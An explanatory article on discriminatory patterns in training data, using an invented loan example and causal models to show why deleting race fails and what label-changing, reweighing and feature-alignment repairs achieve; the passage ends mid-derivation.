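# Removing discriminatory patterns from training data, and what causal models contribute

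## What is a discriminatory pattern in training data?

Lenders, employers and courts increasingly rely on statistical models when they decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. A learning algorithm derives the rules of such a model from training data, which are records of earlier cases and how they ended. If the earlier decisions were discriminatory, the records reflect that discrimination, and the model is likely to repeat it.

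A discriminatory pattern in training data is an unjustified link between a recorded outcome and a protected attribute. Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex or age, on which law or ethics forbids unjustified distinctions. Counting is enough to find a link, but judging whether it is unjustified requires some view of how it came about and what a decision-maker may fairly consider. Some researchers therefore use causal models, which describe what influences what.

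The problem predates modern machine learning. In December 1986, two senior lecturers at St George's Hospital Medical School in London told the Commission for Racial Equality that a computer program for screening applicants discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, say that a member of staff had developed the program to save work, and partly in the hope of making selection more consistent. Consistency alone does not make selection fair, because a program can apply an unfair rule as consistently as a fair one. According to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), the record of a parliamentary answer, the school accepted the allegations and revised its admissions procedures.

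### How a model comes to repeat past decisions

Training data are usually a table in which each row describes one person. The row contains features, such as income and postcode, and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. The training algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model then applies the same relationships between features and labels to people whose outcomes are not yet known.

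This procedure does not distinguish labels that record sound judgements from labels that record prejudice. Suppose that, among applicants with the same income and postcode, loan officers approved 80% from one racial group and 70% from another. A model that estimates 80% and 70% fits these records perfectly. A model that estimated 75% for both groups would fit them less well, so training would push it back towards the unequal figures.

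Ordinary testing does not expose the fault either. Developers typically hold back some of the records and check the model's predictions against them, but those records come from the same loan officers. Barocas (2019) observes in the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that models built on tainted examples would appear to perform well under standard evaluation methods. A proper check would need the assessment each applicant should have received, which was never recorded.

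### Three ways into the records

Making a dataset involves choosing a population, sampling people from it, and then deciding which features and labels to measure and how. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) describes these steps as the start of every machine learning project. Discrimination can enter at each step, through the labels, the features, or the selection of people.

Biased labels are the most obvious case. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, a submission to the US regulator of employment discrimination, Barocas and Selbst (2015) give the example of an employer who has consistently rejected jobseekers with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model trained on those hiring decisions may learn to reject them too. The same happens where managers have rated disabled workers below colleagues who perform no better, because the model is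 trained to reproduce the ratings as if they were accurate. Regulators have raised this concern about lending. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports the allegation that the lender, Earnest, trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". Earnest's agreement with the office states that the company did not admit the allegations.

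Predicting what borrowers did instead of what loan officers decided sometimes helps a lender avoid this problem, but records of behaviour can be biased too. For example, models that advise judges on pretrial release commonly use re-arrest as their measure of crime. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) points out that people whom the police are more likely to arrest for the same conduct will then look more criminal in the data.

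Features can also reflect unequal treatment, sometimes because they are mismeasured. Mitchell and colleagues note that records of past repayment may cover only loans from formal banks, while immigrant communities, at least historically, borrowed more through informal channels, so the records understate how reliably their members repaid. Accurate features can reflect unequal treatment too. If employers have paid one group less, a payslip correctly reports the lower wage, and more careful measurement would not remove the effect of that treatment.

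An accurate feature may also be a proxy, a variable that carries information about the protected attribute, as a postcode does about race in a segregated city. Barocas and Selbst report that the company Evolv found the distance from home to work to be among the best predictors of whether an employee would leave. Because of residential segregation, that distance could also track race, and Evolv dropped it. In the Earnest case, the disputed feature was the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. According to *Disparate Impact Lives*, a note on the settlement by the law firm Paul Hastings, the attorney general alleged that using this feature led to disparities between groups in approval rates and loan terms.

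The remaining source of discriminatory patterns is unequal representation in the records. Barocas and Selbst imagine a firm with only a handful of older employees in some job, all of them good at it but with different credentials from their younger colleagues. Because the data include so few older employees, a model trained on them learns to favor the credentials of the young. Lending has a similar problem, which statisticians call selective labels. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so the applicants it refused have no repayment record. Other people are missing from the data entirely because the lender did not advertise to them or discouraged them from applying. Correcting the labels would not fix these omissions, since every record in the dataset can already be accurate.

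### The terms of law and statistics

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably explicitly because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when decisions based on an apparently neutral attribute still produce unjustified distinctions. The standard example is redlining, where a lender decides by postcode and so, in effect, by race.

US law has a similar but not identical pair of terms. Disparate treatment covers decisions that formally use the protected attribute and decisions with discriminatory intent, so a lender who uses postcodes to exclude Black applicants commits it even though the rule never mentions race. Disparate impact covers neutral practices that burden one group without sufficient justification. In an employment claim of disparate impact, as Barocas and Selbst describe it, the plaintiff first shows a disproportionate effect. The employer may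 answer that the practice is a business necessity, and the plaintiff may then reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Statistical criteria compare groups by their rates. Write A for the protected attribute, Ŷ for the model's decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal) and Y for the true outcome (1 for an applicant who would repay). Demographic parity is the condition that all groups receive the favourable outcome at the same rate:

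P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, makes the comparison separately for each true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Under this criterion, a lender must approve the same share of each group among people who would repay, and must also do so among people who would default. Hardt and colleagues call both sorts of criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on how outcome, decision and protected attribute vary together, not on how the groups came to differ.

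### A loan example

Causal models are meant to supply that missing part. A small example, used again in later sections, introduces them. Its structure comes from *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017), and its numbers are invented.

A bank has a file of past loan applications, with each applicant's race, income and postcode and the bank's decision. Race connects to the decision along three paths:

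- Race → Loan
- Race → Postcode → Loan
- Race → Income → Loan

A diagram like this is a causal graph. An arrow means that one variable directly influences another, and a missing arrow means that there is no direct influence. Postcode and Income are mediators, variables on a causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome. The arrow from Race to Income represents whatever in the society makes incomes differ by race, and does not imply anything about ability or biology.

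The graph gives no quantities. A structural causal model adds them, in the form of equations and background randomness that together produce each variable. Let there be two racial groups of equal size, one advantaged and one disadvantaged. In the advantaged group 60% of applicants have a high income, against 40% in the other. In the advantaged group 80% live in a favoured postcode, against 30%. Within each group, income and postcode are independent. The bank's past behaviour follows one formula:

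approval probability = 0.1 + 0.4 (if income is high) + 0.2 (if the postcode is favoured) + 0.1 (if the applicant belongs to the advantaged group)

| Income and postcode | Share of advantaged group | Approval probability | Share of disadvantaged group | Approval probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, favoured postcode | 48% | 0.8 | 12% | 0.7 |
| High income, other postcode | 12% | 0.6 | 28% | 0.5 |
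| Low income, favoured postcode | 32% | 0.4 | 18% | 0.3 |
| Low income, other postcode | 8% | 0.2 | 42% | 0.1 |

A full model can be used to predict the effect of an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The usual notation is do(X = x), and the result generally differs from what one sees in the cases where X happens to equal x. In the bank's file, 59% of applicants from favoured postcodes got a loan and 30% of the rest did, a difference of 29 points. If every applicant moved to a favoured postcode, with race and income unchanged, the approval rate would be 55%. If they all moved to other postcodes instead, it would be 35%. The postcode itself therefore accounts for 20 points, as the formula implies.

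The other nine points come from confounding. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together even if neither causes the other. Here Race is a confounder of Postcode and Loan. Eight in every eleven residents of the favoured postcodes belong to the advantaged group, whose members are more likely to get a loan whatever their postcode, because they have higher incomes and the bank directly favours them.

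A counterfactual describes what would have happened to a particular person if some variable had been different. To work this out, the model has to hold fixed everything about the person that the change would not affect, which it does through the background randomness. In a model of loan applications, this randomness can be three random draws between 0 and 1 for each applicant. Income is high if the first draw falls below the group's share of high incomes, the postcode is favoured if the second falls below the group's share of favoured postcodes, and the bank approves the loan if the third falls below the approval probability.

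Suppose a woman from the disadvantaged group has draws of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45. Her first draw is above 0.4 and her second above 0.3, so she has a low income and lives outside the favoured postcodes. Her approval probability is 0.1, and the bank turns her down. Had she belonged to the advantaged group, the same draws would have given her a high income, a favoured postcode, an approval probability of 0.8, and the loan. Changing only the race entry on her application, by contrast, would leave her income and postcode the same and raise her approval probability only to 0.2, so the bank would still refuse her. In real data, nobody observes the draws, so any statement about what would have happened to her depends heavily on the assumed equations.

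What remains is the comparison that an auditor would probably make first, between the approval rates of the two groups:

- advantaged group: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.60
- disadvantaged group: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.32

The bank approved 60% of one group and 32% of the other, so its decisions fail demographic parity by 28 points. Zhang and colleagues show that when no arrow points into Race, such a gap equals the total causal effect of race on the decision, along all paths. They consider this condition reasonable because a protected attribute is an inherent part of a person. Mitchell and colleagues draw the graph differently, with a long historical process influencing both a person's race and the socioeconomic position into which that person is born. On their graph, part of the gap could reflect that shared history rather than an effect of race.

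Even if one accepts the simpler graph, the total combines different kinds of influence. Zhang and colleagues count the direct arrow as direct discrimination and the path through the postcode as redlining. They treat the path through income as explainable, because a bank may reasonably refuse someone who earns too little. They measure each portion as a path-specific effect, the part of the influence that travels along chosen paths. But they explain the income difference by saying that some racial groups tend to be "under-paid", which some readers will take to mean discrimination by someone other than the bank. It is therefore unclear how much of the 28-point gap is discrimination.

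## Why does deleting race or sex from the data not remove it?

The bank could delete the race column and train its model on the remaining data instead of working out which parts of the gap are unfair. This approach is called fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, gives the example of leaving gender and ethnicity off résumés. It describes the approach as "generally insufficient" because proxies for the deleted attributes remain in the data.

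### The loan example without race

A model given only income and postcode can make just four predictions, one for each combination. The prediction that best fits the bank's file is the average approval rate of the applicants with that combination. Of the applicants with a high income and a favoured postcode, 80% belong to the advantaged group and have an approval rate of 0.8. The other 20% have an approval rate of 0.7, so the average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78. The same calculation gives the other three predictions.

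| Income and postcode | Share who belong to the advantaged group | Predicted approval without race |
|---|---|---|
| High income, favoured postcode | 80% | 78% |
| High income, other postcode | 30% | 53% |
| Low income, favoured postcode | 64% | 36% |
| Low income, other postcode | 16% | 12% |

Each group's approval rate is the average of these predictions, weighted by how many of its members fall into each combination:

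- advantaged group: 0.48 × 0.78 + 0.12 × 0.53 + 0.32 × 0.364 + 0.08 × 0.116 = 0.564
- disadvantaged group: 0.12 × 0.78 + 0.28 × 0.53 + 0.18 × 0.364 + 0.42 × 0.116 = 0.356

Deleting race has narrowed the gap only from 28 points to about 21.

Most of the remaining gap comes from income and postcode, which differ between the groups and which the bank rewarded in their own right. If the bank had simply stopped adding 0.1 for members of the advantaged group, the gap would have been 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, or 18 points. The other 3 points or so are direct racial preference that has survived the deletion. Writing out the race-blind model's prediction shows where it went:

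0.1 + 0.4 (if income is high) + 0.2 (if the postcode is favoured) + 0.1 × P(advantaged group | income, postcode)

In the bank's own formula, the last term was 0.1 for the advantaged group and zero for everyone else. With race deleted, it is 0.1 times the probability that a person with this income and postcode belongs to the advantaged group. The postcode now partly stands in for race, so a favoured one adds about 25 percentage points to an applicant's chances instead of 20. The change raises the chances of a disadvantaged applicant with a high income and a favoured postcode from 70% to 78%, and lowers those of an advantaged applicant with neither from 20% to 12%.

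The better the remaining features predict race, the closer the probability in the formula comes to 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If they predicted race perfectly, deleting race would achieve nothing, and the full 28-point gap would remain.

The bank could also delete the postcode, which would reduce the gap to about 9 points because the example has only one strong proxy. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020), reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, describes a harder case. A model that advises on parole might omit ethnic origin but keep the number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in policing. Kusner and Loftus write that because most data are biased to some degree, researchers may have to choose between removing everything and keeping biased data.

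### Many weak signals

To test how much proxies matter in real datasets, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, first trained a model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000, but only 0.69 for race in Compas, a dataset about reoffending.

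The researchers then added discrimination by changing some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They trained models on this data without the protected attribute and tested them on records with unchanged labels. In Adult, before any labels were changed, the models correctly identified high-earning women 8 percentage points less often than high-earning men. Changing a fifth of the high-earning women's labels widened this gap to 21 points, and changing all of them widened it to 55. In Compas, the corresponding gap was 17 points before any change and 15 after the researchers changed every favourable label in the disadvantaged group. When proxies are weak, a model cannot separate the group with wrong labels from the other group, so it becomes less accurate for both.

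Text offers many more possible proxies than a loan file. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on interviews with five people familiar with the project, described programs that Amazon had been building since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models for particular jobs and locations to recognise some 50,000 terms from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in a women's chess club, and the graduates of two women's colleges.

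Amazon edited its recruiting models to ignore certain terms associated with women, but could not be sure that the models would not find others. The models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' résumés and which few people would think of deleting. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models recommended unqualified people for all manner of jobs. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

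In medical images, researchers have struggled even to identify the proxy for race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally believed to be almost impossible. Their three main collections of chest X-rays covered about 209,000 patients. The models reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on patients held back from training, and 0.96 to 0.98 on X-rays from a different collection. On mammograms, the AUC was 0.81. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, later gave 480 chest X-rays to three radiologists, who identified race only marginally better than chance.

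Gichoya and colleagues could not explain how their models predicted race from medical images. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, from diagnoses at most 0.61, and from a combination of age, sex, disease and body build 0.65. When the researchers cropped the images, one ninth of an image was usually enough for almost the same performance. The models could still predict race when the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, even when the researchers themselves could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. They concluded that it could be impossible to make such models "colorblind" by removing race from the images.

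Later work partly explains how models predict race from some kinds of scan. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found that models relied mostly on areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that models could not predict race nearly as well from heart ultrasound and did not transfer well between institutions. It attributed the accuracy they did achieve to known confounders.

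A model that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to make a diagnosis, and the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that X-ray models whose internal features revealed more about patients' age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses. For race, this correlation was 0.71 when the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs. Removing the demographic signal closed gaps on data from the original hospital, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals.

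In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed from each model's internal features whatever a linear formula could use to predict race. Diagnostic AUC fell by only 0.0015 on average, while the average gap between racial groups was 0.069. Removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow that gap, which followed differences in how common the findings were in each group. The test covered only linear use of race, and a more flexible model could still predict race from the altered features with an AUC of 0.91. Deleting race may therefore leave some of it in the data and miss the cause of the disparity.

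### What deletion takes away

Measuring discrimination also requires the race column. Without it, nobody could calculate that the bank approved 60% of one group and 32% of the other. Most repairs to the data, such as giving some records more weight than others, need the column too.

Auditors who lack data on race often guess it from other information. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), wrong guesses mix members of different groups together, which shrinks the estimated disparities even when most guesses are right. They can also produce false signs of unfairness.

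*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that equal treatment of the guessed groups does not guarantee equal treatment of the real ones either. The loan example can be extended to show the same problem. An auditor who assigns each applicant to the group that is more common at that income and postcode would count everyone in a favoured postcode as advantaged and everyone else as disadvantaged. Suppose a lender refuses all low-income applicants, approves every high-income applicant outside the favoured postcodes, and approves 81% of high-income applicants inside them. The lender then approves 44% of each guessed group, so the auditor finds no gap. The real approval rates are 51% for the advantaged group and 38% for the disadvantaged group.

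Deletion can also worsen predictions for the people it is meant to protect. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (2025) examined a model that informs decisions about how often to screen women. Without race and ethnicity, the model predicted only 61% as many advanced cancers among Black women as actually occurred. Of the Black women who developed advanced cancer, the original model had classified 75.3% as intermediate or high risk, compared with only 47.5% for the version without race and ethnicity.

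One reason is that the same entry can mean different things for different groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) links an error of this kind partly to family history being under-reported more in some groups than in others. A model without race must treat a blank family history the same way for everyone, although for some patients it means missing information rather than healthy relatives. In that study, Black participants made up 74.4% of the half the algorithm rated as higher risk when it included race, and 66.1% when it did not. Lenders face the same difficulty with immigrants who repaid informal loans that no bank recorded.

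Removing race is sometimes harmless. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) describes a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. The 2007 version gave Black and Hispanic women a 15–18% lower likelihood of success than White women, with no clear biological basis. A 2021 version replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic hypertension and performed equally well.

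Replacing race with other variables works only if they measure the right things. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) kept race in its model because neighbourhood deprivation, the usual substitute, may not describe an individual. In its cohort, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. It estimated that dropping race would understate risk by about 3 percentage points for a Black patient at average predicted risk.

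### When the label measures the wrong thing

Biased labels are a harder problem than the features discussed so far, because labels define what counts as a correct prediction. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, changing a fifth of the high-earning women's labels in the Adult dataset did as much damage as leaving women out of the training data entirely. They suggest that omitting a group may be better than including it with mildly biased labels, but most of the differences supporting this are smaller than the variation between training runs.

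The best-known real case involves an algorithm that excluded race from the start. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial product that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year.

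The researchers obtained the algorithm's inputs, scores and outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

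The algorithm did well at predicting cost, the label it was trained on. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, $5,147 and $4,995 at the median. But at the same score, Black patients were less healthy, with worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, and White patients had 3.8.

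The two findings are compatible because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues mention barriers to reaching care, differences in how doctors treat Black patients, and lower trust in the health system as possible reasons. Whatever the reasons, an accurate prediction of cost would understate Black patients' need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is reliable and well measured.

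To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained three new models, again without race, changing only the label.

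| Label that the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, though the group then accounted for somewhat less of the spending. Doctors, who made many of the final enrolment decisions, had corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

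The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. With a new label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label biases "are fixable", and fixing this one required no new statistical technique. But the fix depended on the hospital having a better measure of health in its records. Even that measure is imperfect, because people with poor access to doctors are less likely to be diagnosed. The bank in the loan example has no comparable measure to replace its officers' decisions.

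### Missing labels and feedback

The bank could train on repayment instead, but it would have repayment records for only 60% of the advantaged applicants and 32% of the disadvantaged ones, a problem known as selective labels.

Besides the shortage of records, officers may have acted on information that the file omits. Suppose that half the applicants in each group have a good reference from an employer, which the officers read but do not record. People with a reference repay 90% of the time and people without one 50%, so both groups would repay 70% of the time if everyone got a loan. If the officers demand a reference only from disadvantaged applicants, the recorded repayment rates will be 70% for the advantaged group and 90% for the disadvantaged group. This prejudice makes the disadvantaged group look more reliable than it is, but other hidden rules would have the opposite effect. The bank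 cannot tell from the file which has happened, and more records from the same officers would not help. It could approve some applicants at random to find out, but would have to accept the extra defaults.

Once a model is in use, its decisions help create the next training set. Suppose the bank approves loans at the race-blind model's predicted rates for a year, then retrains on those decisions. Both groups now have the same approval rate within each combination of income and postcode, so the new data contain no visible preference for the advantaged group. But retraining produces the same model, with the same 21-point gap and the same extra weight on postcode, which an auditor could easily mistake for ordinary lending policy.

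A strict cut-off would make matters worse. If the bank approved only applicants whose predicted chance exceeded 60%, it would lend to everyone with both a high income and a favoured postcode and to nobody else. It would approve 48% of the advantaged group and 12% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 36 points. Most of the increase in the gap comes from approving fewer applicants overall, 30% instead of 46%. But the next training set would contain a refusal for every other applicant, including the many whom the officers used to approve. Those people would also lose the chance to build a repayment record with the bank.

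Policing can produce a similar loop. Ceccon and colleagues note that it tends to target poorer neighbourhoods. If a police force sends more patrols wherever a model predicts crime, officers will probably record more offences there, even if the actual crime rate is the same as elsewhere. A model trained on those records will then predict still more crime there. Deleting race from the records would not interrupt this loop, because the predictions depend on location.

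## What do repairs based on group statistics achieve?

A bank that keeps the race column can use it to repair the loan file before training, then leave race out of the model. The earliest repair methods need no causal graph. They compare how often each group receives the favourable label, or how each group's features are distributed, and change the data until the groups match. In the loan file, this means closing the 28-point gap between approval rates of 60% and 32%.

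### Changing labels

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a repair they call massaging. It changes labels in pairs: one refused member of the disadvantaged group becomes approved, and one approved member of the other group becomes refused. The total number of approvals stays the same, which matters to a bank with a fixed amount to lend. The number of pairs needed is

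pairs = gap × (size of group 1) × (size of group 2) / (total number of records)

Their illustration has five men and five women applying for jobs. The employer accepted four of the men and two of the women, a gap of 40 percentage points, so the formula gives 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1 pair of labels to switch. To choose the pair, they train a model on the unrepaired data to estimate each applicant's chance of acceptance. Among the rejected women, one has a 40% chance and the other two have 2%. Among the accepted men, the lowest estimate is 69%. The method switches the labels of the woman at 40% and the man at 69%.

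Choosing borderline cases keeps the loss of accuracy small, but it doesn't show that this particular woman was wronged. The estimates used to choose them come from a model trained on the same suspect labels. Kamiran and Calders avoid assumptions about which labels are wrong, because such assumptions would favour the methods built on them.

With 1,000 loan applicants, 500 in each group, massaging reverses the decisions for 70 pairs of applicants. In each pair, it approves a refused applicant from the disadvantaged group and refuses an approved applicant from the advantaged group. It picks the refused applicants with the best prospects, who all have high incomes, and the approved applicants with the worst prospects, who all have low incomes. In the repaired data, the approval rate is 91% for high-income disadvantaged applicants and only 1% for low-income advantaged applicants. Income now matters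 far more than it did in the bank's own decisions.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders consider massaging "rather intrusive" and offer a second method, reweighing, which leaves every label as it is. Each record receives a weight that determines how much it counts in training:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the actual share. Combinations that are rarer than they would be under independence therefore get more weight. For training algorithms that cannot use weights, the same calculation gives the number of records of each kind to duplicate or drop.

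In the loan file, each group is half of the applicants and the bank approved 46% overall, so the weights are:

- advantaged and approved: 0.5 × 0.46 / 0.30 = 0.77
- advantaged and refused: 0.5 × 0.54 / 0.20 = 1.35
- disadvantaged and approved: 0.5 × 0.46 / 0.16 = 1.44
- disadvantaged and refused: 0.5 × 0.54 / 0.34 = 0.79

Both groups now have a weighted approval rate of 46%. Splitting the applicants by income shows what each repair did to get there.

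| Applicants | Approval rate in original file | After massaging | After reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, high income | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| Disadvantaged, high income | 56% | 91% | 70% |
| Advantaged, low income | 36% | 1% | 24% |
| Disadvantaged, low income | 16% | 16% | 26% |
| All advantaged | 60% | 46% | 46% |
| All disadvantaged | 32% | 46% | 46% |

Originally, disadvantaged applicants were 20 points behind at each income level, half because of the bank's direct preference and half because of postcodes. Removing only those two influences would have equalised the rates within each level and left an overall gap of 8 points due to the difference in incomes. Reweighing erases those 8 points too, which it can do only by putting disadvantaged applicants ahead of advantaged ones with similar incomes. Someone who regards the income difference as itself the result of discrimination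 may welcome this, but the method involves no such judgement, since the formula for the weights contains only group and label.

The equal rates also hold only in the weighted file. A race-blind model trained on it would approve about 54% of real advantaged applicants and 38% of real disadvantaged ones. This 16-point gap is smaller than the 21-point gap left by deleting race. A gap remains because, as before, advantaged applicants more often have a high income and a favoured postcode. Training on the massaged file also gives approval rates of about 54% and 38%.

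Letting the model use race would reduce the gap after reweighing to 6 points. But among applicants with a high income and a favoured postcode, the model would give disadvantaged people an 81% chance of approval, compared with 69% for advantaged people. Kamiran and Calders rule this out, partly because a lender may be legally accountable for such "reverse discrimination". US law could regard it as disparate treatment.

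Both repairs usually make the model less accurate. Kamiran and Calders prove that if a model starts out reproducing the labels perfectly, the two groups are the same size, and the number of approvals is fixed, accuracy falls by at least half a point for each point the gap narrows. Closing the 28-point loan gap would lower accuracy by 14 points, which matches the 140 labels in 1,000 that massaging changes. But accuracy here only measures agreement with the bank's past decisions, and the repair is meant to produce some disagreement with them.

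### Aligning features

Other methods keep the labels and change the features. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (*Certifying and removing disparate impact*, 2014) start from a US regulator's rule of thumb that a selection process is suspect if one group's success rate is no more than 80% of the other's. The bank's ratio is 32/60, or 53%. They prove that a dataset can produce such a result only if its features reveal group membership well enough.

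They measure how well the group can be guessed from the features by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the guesser's error rates in the two groups. The data pass if even the best guesser's balanced error rate is above 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that is selected. For the bank, β is 0.32, so the threshold is 46%. Guessing race from the postcode is wrong for 20% of advantaged applicants and 30% of disadvantaged ones, an average of 25%, so the loan file fails.

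To repair such a file, Feldman and colleagues find each person's rank within their own group and replace the original value with the value at that rank in a common distribution. With two groups, this is halfway between the groups' values at that rank. In their example, which uses invented test scores, women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. The repair preserves the order within each group, but the score alone no longer gives any information about sex.

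Users can also move every value only part of the way, accepting some disparity in return for better predictions. Either way, the method treats every difference between the groups as something to remove. If the bank aligned incomes, an applicant with the disadvantaged group's median income would appear to earn as much as one with the other group's median income, whether or not she could afford the repayments.

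The repair ranks each feature's values, so in their experiments Feldman and colleagues discarded unordered categories, which would include ordinary postcodes. They also repair each feature separately. After this repair, two groups can have identical distributions of income and of savings but still differ in how strongly the two are correlated, and a flexible model can use that difference to tell the groups apart.

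### Representations that hide the group

A more ambitious repair replaces each record with a new set of numbers, called a representation, that keeps what helps predict the label but hides the group. Feldman and colleagues credit Zemel and others with an early version, in which an algorithm learns the representation from the data. This approach is attractive because an organisation could prepare the representation once and let others train any model on it.

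A simple representation of the loan file has one number per applicant. Every high-income applicant outside the favoured postcodes gets a 1, and so do four in nine of the high-income applicants inside them, chosen at random. Everyone else gets a 0. One third of each group then has a 1, so no decision based on this number alone can favour either group. The number is still useful to a lender because everyone with a 1 has a high income.

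This protection lasts only as long as the population stays the same. Suppose incomes change so that 60% of each group earns a high income, but the groups still live where they did. The same rule now gives a 1 to 50% of the disadvantaged group and 33% of the advantaged group. A lender that approves everyone with a 1 would create a 17-point gap in approval rates, even though the representation guaranteed no gap in the original population.

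Hiding the group can also conflict with equalized odds, which requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would default. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of the other would repay, and a lender approves 90% of future repayers and 20% of future defaulters in both groups. The lender satisfies equalized odds but approves 69% of the first group and 55% of the second. If the representation hid the group completely, the overall approval rates would have to match. Under equalized odds, they can match only if the lender approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which would make the representation useless for lending. Since the groups' true rates differ from one task to another, no single useful representation can guarantee every kind of fairness in every later task.

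### Why clean data can produce unequal predictions

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), whose causal graph underlies the loan example, prove in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* that a model trained on data without a gap can still make predictions with one. All these repairs assume that it will not. In the proof, they count the whole effect of the protected attribute as discrimination, so they measure discrimination as the difference in approval rates.

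One source of error is the model's own mistakes. For each group, take the percentage of people whom the model wrongly approves, judged by the labels in the repaired file, and subtract the percentage whom it wrongly refuses. The difference between the two groups' results is the error bias, and

gap in predictions = gap in training labels + error bias

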